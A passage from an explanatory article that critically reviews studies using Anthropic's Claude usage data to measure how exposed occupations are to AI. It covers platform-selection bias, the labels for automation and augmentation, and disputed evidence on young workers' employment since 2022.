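To remove the effect of platform selection, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its ratio $\psi_o$. The estimate for observed exposure then shrinks by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and the estimate for Copilot shrinks by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. They had predicted that Copilot's would change less because its mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's, but with only two platforms, the prediction could easily have come true by chance. Even without reweighting, excluding the pandemic years brings the estimate for observed exposure close to zero.

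Reweighting works only if an occupation's score is its true exposure multiplied by $\psi_o$, apart from some error. Doubling an occupation's conversations must therefore double its score. The method assumes this, and the results can't confirm it.

For plain conversation shares, the correction removes too much. Dividing the 32% share for computer and mathematical jobs by 9.4 gives 3.4%, which is just the share of Americans who work in those jobs. The same happens for every occupation, so the corrected figures contain no information about AI use. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this, but they also present a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund in which 39% of the money goes to different occupations when employment shares replace conversation shares. Allocating the fund by employment share would give the most money to the largest occupations even if nobody in them had ever used AI.

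For observed exposure, the assumption is wrong. Once a task has 100 observations, further conversations don't add to its coverage. Programmers would still score 75% if they used Claude twice as much, provided they delegated the same proportion of the work. Dividing by 9.4 turns that 75% into 8%. Now take an invented kitchen job in which Claude helps with a single task that fills 2% of the day. It scores 1%, and dividing by 0.08 raises this to 12.5%, so the kitchen worker overtakes the programmer. (The example applies each group's ratio to a single occupation.)

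The published results suggest that something like this has happened. Yin and Ogut report that customer service representatives rise 145 places after reweighting, which would be impossible starting from Massenkoff and McCrory's ranking, where they are already second. According to the caption of an appendix figure, the starting list ranks occupations by conversation share rather than by observed exposure.

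The same doubt applies to Yin and Ogut's result on projected job growth. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. Yin and Ogut put the difference at 0.70 percentage points over a decade for each standard deviation of exposure. After reweighting, it falls to 0.38, and they conclude that platform selection accounts for 45% of the original link. But dividing a score by an unsuitable number often weakens its link with anything else. The fall to 0.38 therefore shows that the result is sensitive to this adjustment, but the 45% is not a reliable estimate of the bias.

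A simpler test in the same study is more damaging to observed exposure. When Yin and Ogut replace it with the share of workers who say they use AI at work, the link with projected growth turns positive, with growth 1.67 points higher for each standard deviation of reported use. Because this measure comes from a survey of workers, the makeup of a chatbot's user base can't explain the result. The two measures needn't agree, since observed exposure gives extra weight to tasks that people hand over entirely, and the survey had enough answers for only 270 occupations. Still, the negative link that Massenkoff and McCrory offered as "some validation" of their score now looks like very weak support. They had called it slight themselves, and they noted that the Bureau's past forecasts had added little to simply extending existing trends.

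Platform selection distorts observed exposure, but mainly through the minimum of 100. If two equally large occupations use AI equally often, one through Claude and the other through ChatGPT, the first may score highly while the second gets zero. Dividing a zero by any ratio leaves it at zero, so only data from other chatbots could correct this. Massenkoff and McCrory, who wrote before Yin and Ogut's criticism, say their method can easily incorporate other usage data.

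### Other tests from 2026

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate how far AI could help with 44 kinds of task in British jobs. In a 2026 revision, they compared these ratings with the Index's data on Claude traffic. For all nine models, tasks with higher ratings also drew more Claude conversations, so the Index seems to reflect, at least partly, which tasks suit AI. However, the traffic figures combine all of Claude's users, so programmers' habits still affect which tasks rank highest. Henseke and colleagues also caution that the data cover only one assistant.

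Mouchel and colleagues, at MIT, tested more directly how Claude data change an exposure score. They had seven models rate nearly 19,000 pairs of tasks and occupations, then adjusted the combined ratings to fit Anthropic's task scores. The adjustment moved exposure towards better-paid occupations. This could be because well-paid workers use AI more or because they are more likely to use Claude in particular, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had an Anthropic score above zero. They warn that a zero may mean that people use another product for the task, as lawyers do with specialised legal services, so they also publish a version that uses no Claude data.

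Surveys avoid this problem by including people who use any chatbot, or none. Yin and Ogut found that no platform-based score had a rank correlation above 0.41 with reported AI use at work, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of occupations. They also cite a study by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher in which the most common 5% of tasks made up 57% of AI use according to chat data but 19% according to workers. That gap is partly due to conversations being assigned to the wrong tasks. Noise in the survey, which includes occupations with as few as five respondents, must also explain some of the low correlation. A larger survey that asked the same workers about their job, their tasks and the chatbots they use would do more to settle whether Claude's users represent the workforce than collecting more Claude conversations would.

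## Automation, augmentation and the "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study

The Index also records how users and Claude divide the work. Claude sorts each conversation into one of five patterns, and Anthropic groups the patterns under two labels, automation and augmentation. These were the approximate shares in the first report:

| Pattern | What the user does | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further discussion | 28% | Automation |
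| Feedback loop | Reports results back until the task works, as in debugging | 15% | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the work together with Claude | 31% | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | 23% | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has Claude check or improve existing work | 3% | Augmentation |

Automation therefore came to 43% and augmentation to 57%. Claude could also answer "none" if no pattern fitted.

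On Justified Posteriors, Fradkin said that task iteration, which is labelled augmentation, looked a lot like a feedback loop to him, which is labelled automation. The two patterns make up 46% of conversations, so automation's share would be 28% if both counted as augmentation and 74% if both counted as automation. Fradkin also noticed that the example of a directive conversation was a request to format technical documentation, which the user had presumably written, so a directive conversation can cover just the last step of a job that the user mostly did themselves.

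The split has since changed. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* put it at about half and half in January 2026, with augmentation slightly ahead. Among businesses using the API, automation's share reached 77%, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. This is unsurprising because a company's software usually sends a request without anyone there to discuss the answer.

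### The cotton gin

Benzell liked the five patterns but objected strongly to the two labels. After more than a decade of studying automation, he knew of no good definition of it. He thought the word should mean a technology that reduces demand for labour, and nothing in a chat shows whether that will happen.

Benzell gave the example of the cotton gin, Eli Whitney's machine for removing the seeds from cotton. It took over nearly all of this slow work, which enslaved people in the American South had done by hand. Demand for slave labour then rose sharply because cheaper American cotton could outcompete European wool and linen, and Benzell said that if the gin automated anyone's job, it was that of shepherds.

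The same conversations with Claude could accompany either a rise or a fall in the total hours people work. Suppose AI lets translators work twice as fast, and the price of a translation halves. If customers then order three times as many translations, translators work 50% more hours in total. If customers order only one and a half times as many, total hours fall by a quarter.

Fradkin partly defended the term, which he thought made more sense for an occupation than for a task. Cash machines took over some of a bank teller's tasks and left others. If a technology took over every task in an occupation, the workers might find jobs elsewhere, but they would not necessarily gain from growth in the rest of the economy. Benzell accepted that a worker who becomes ten times as productive will probably spend fewer hours on that job, but he did not think this was inevitable.

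Fradkin's version is reasonable, but in the first report only about 4% of occupations had Claude use in at least three quarters of their tasks. "Delegation" and "collaboration" would describe the conversations better, without implying anything about jobs.

### Matching Claude conversations to payrolls

The labels matter more when economists use them to explain employment, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and kept only full-time workers with a known job title at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to July 2025. This left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.

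"Canaries in the Coal Mine" ranked occupations by the share of related Claude conversations that the first Index report had labelled automation, and separately by the share labelled augmentation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen since late 2022 in the occupations with the highest automation shares, but not in those with the highest augmentation shares. The top fifth of occupations by augmentation share had some of the fastest employment growth for that age group.

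The study's best-known finding is a 13% relative decline in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. That figure uses the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* rather than the Index. It comes from a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a general hiring slump at a firm can't produce it. The charts for automation and augmentation show employment trends without that control.

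The Index was still important to how the team interpreted their results. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, called the contrast between the two labels striking and a potential sign that AI had caused the decline. Higher interest rates, for example, might reduce hiring in office jobs generally, but it is hard to see why they would not reduce it in jobs where people collaborate with Claude.

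### From a style of conversation to lost jobs

The groups differ in how much people use Claude as well as in how they use it. Occupations in the highest automation group averaged 0.73% of conversations each, compared with 0.05% in the lowest and 0.33% in the most augmentative fifth. The occupations where young workers' employment fell therefore had more than twice as much Claude use as those where young workers did well, so the amount of use might explain the contrast just as well as the type of use does. Overall Claude use also predicted employment declines for young workers.

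The two least augmentative groups averaged 0.01% and 0.09% of conversations. In a sample of a million, 0.01% is 100 conversations, few enough that misclassified ones can skew the results. Many conversations in these groups were labelled "none". A low augmentation share therefore often means that people hardly use Claude for such work, rather than that they delegate it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclosed these figures and repeated the analysis without the occupations with low Claude use. The results were similar, so the pattern probably did not come from a few stray conversations. But this check does not separate how people use Claude from how much they use it in the remaining occupations. A better test would compare occupations with equal Claude use but different automation shares.

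The dates are also awkward, because the study uses Claude conversations from one week in December 2024 to explain employment since late 2022. This works if the occupations whose workers delegated most to Claude that week were also the ones whose workers delegated most to other chatbots two years earlier. Changes in hiring could even have affected how people used Claude. If a firm had stopped hiring junior programmers in 2023, its senior programmers might have been giving Claude the small jobs that juniors used to do.

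A version of Benzell's point applies to the most doubtful step in "Canaries in the Coal Mine", which is to treat automation conversations as a sign that AI substitutes for workers and augmentation conversations as a sign that it complements them. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on how demand responds. Conversations labelled as augmentation may also involve substitution. If a lawyer asks Claude to check a contract, the conversation counts as augmentation, but the junior colleague who would have checked it may have lost some work.

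Anthropic's September 2025 report cited the study along with another interpretation by the economist Joshua Gans. He suggested that employment of experienced workers grew faster because AI made them more productive and so more in demand. That could explain part of the gap between age groups, but it does not by itself explain why the number of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025.

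### The 2026 revision and the dashboard

Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the study in August 2026, using data up to June. They found no widespread job displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was now 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. This was mainly because firms were hiring fewer young people, rather than losing more of them.

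Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, explain that the measure behind the 19% stood at 15% a year earlier, so the difference between the 19% and the earlier 13% does not mean the effect grew by half. The 19% is also a simple comparison. Young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, or 19% below 1. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

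The team now describe their findings as early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences also began before generative AI was in wide use. After improvements to the data, the estimates that control for firms' overall hiring still point the same way but depend more on how the team set up the regression. This weakens the original 13% figure, which came from that kind of estimate.

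They still argue that AI may play a meaningful role, partly because the declines are concentrated where people use Claude to automate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard tracks this result as new data arrive. The version described in the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses newer Index data, from March 2026. Employment among 22 to 25 year olds again fell or grew more slowly in occupations with a higher automation share. It showed no clear pattern by augmentation share.

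So the automation result does not depend on one week of chats in December 2024. However, the dashboard comes from the same lab and payroll company, so it is not an independent replication. It also gives little support to the more hopeful original finding about augmentation. If augmentation protected young workers' jobs, their employment should improve as the augmentation share rises, but it doesn't do so consistently.

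### Why the Yale Budget Lab saw no effect

In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published a study that seemed to contradict the Stanford one. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues examined the US labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. They also used Anthropic's data, which they called the best source on workers' use of generative AI. Datamation (2025) reported that neither the automation nor the augmentation measure was clearly related to changes in employment or unemployment.

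Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different age groups. The Yale team studied the whole workforce and said its method could miss effects on small groups but would clearly show a large disruption. In the Stanford dashboard's sample, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022, and roughly 60% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if AI had caused the entire 19% shortfall and no older workers had filled the gap, total employment would be only about 0.8% lower. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also finds only modest differences between more and less exposed jobs for workers of all ages.

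Sample size matters too. The Yale team used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages. If its age mix resembled the dashboard's, only about 3,500 would be between 22 and 25, spread across hundreds of occupations. The 2025 Stanford study had 250,000 to 350,000 workers of that age each month.

But ADP's larger sample is not necessarily more representative. ADP's clients are not a cross-section of US employers, and the Stanford team kept only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, which excluded new firms and those that closed. The team reports that the difference between the ADP results and the national surveys is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Age and sample size explain why the Yale team could have missed a real decline among young workers, but they don't show that the decline is as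 large nationally as in the ADP records.

The economist Jed Kolko considered both studies in a review of the research for Brookings. He judged the evidence inconclusive and thought it premature to claim that AI had harmed particular groups of workers, partly because measures of what AI could do and of how people use it rank many occupations differently. Several clerical jobs, for example, score high on exposure and low on current use. This is a serious problem for claims about single occupations, but less so for the broad finding about young workers, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained with both the exposure ratings and overall Claude use.

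Kolko also warned of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. The Index is an obvious case, though he didn't single it out. Economists can download Anthropic's automation and augmentation shares for each occupation, so those shares have become a standard way to distinguish harmful from helpful AI use. If most office workers delegate work to ChatGPT or to software their employer bought, Claude's shares may put their occupations in the wrong group.

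### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that hiring turned down well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Almost half of the total decline in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and they find it implausible that firms could have reorganised around AI in about six months. Google sells AI and would presumably prefer this conclusion, but the dates of job advertisements are fairly easy for others to check.

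They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it specifically hurts young workers. In their example, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds move out of the 22 to 25 age group and no new 22-year-olds join, so the group shrinks by a quarter. The middle age groups stay the same size because as many people enter them as leave.

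This example also weakens the Stanford team's argument that the gap's continued widening long after interest rates had peaked is evidence that AI is the cause. If firms hire only at 22, and hiring drops in spring 2022 and stays low, the group aged 22 to 25 keeps shrinking for four years, until the last people hired before the drop have turned 26. A gap still growing in early 2026 could therefore have begun in 2022. Real firms also hire people of 23 or 24, so the delay should be shorter.

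Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, conceded part of the point about dates. When they controlled for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors had probably contributed to the earlier fall. They did not accept interest rates as the main explanation. On the available estimates, the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates, while construction, for instance, is very sensitive to them and hardly exposed to AI. However, those estimates do not distinguish young workers, the group in dispute, from older ones.

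Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. The pattern was similar when they measured exposure with Claude usage data. Once they allowed the effect of interest rates to vary with exposure, adding the period after ChatGPT's launch to their model explained almost nothing more. But interest rates had one very large rise in these years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that began in 2022.

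Unemployment claims are also a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, since graduates who have never had a job often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also falling behind in well-paid jobs generally. This suggests a broader problem for graduates and fits the Stanford finding that the gap shrinks after accounting for education.

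The evidence on timing makes it unlikely that AI caused the first part of the decline. It is less informative about the period since 2024, when firms had better models and more time to reorganise. The strongest evidence for that period would come from comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, but the results so far conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research summary. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the United States, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged AI use.
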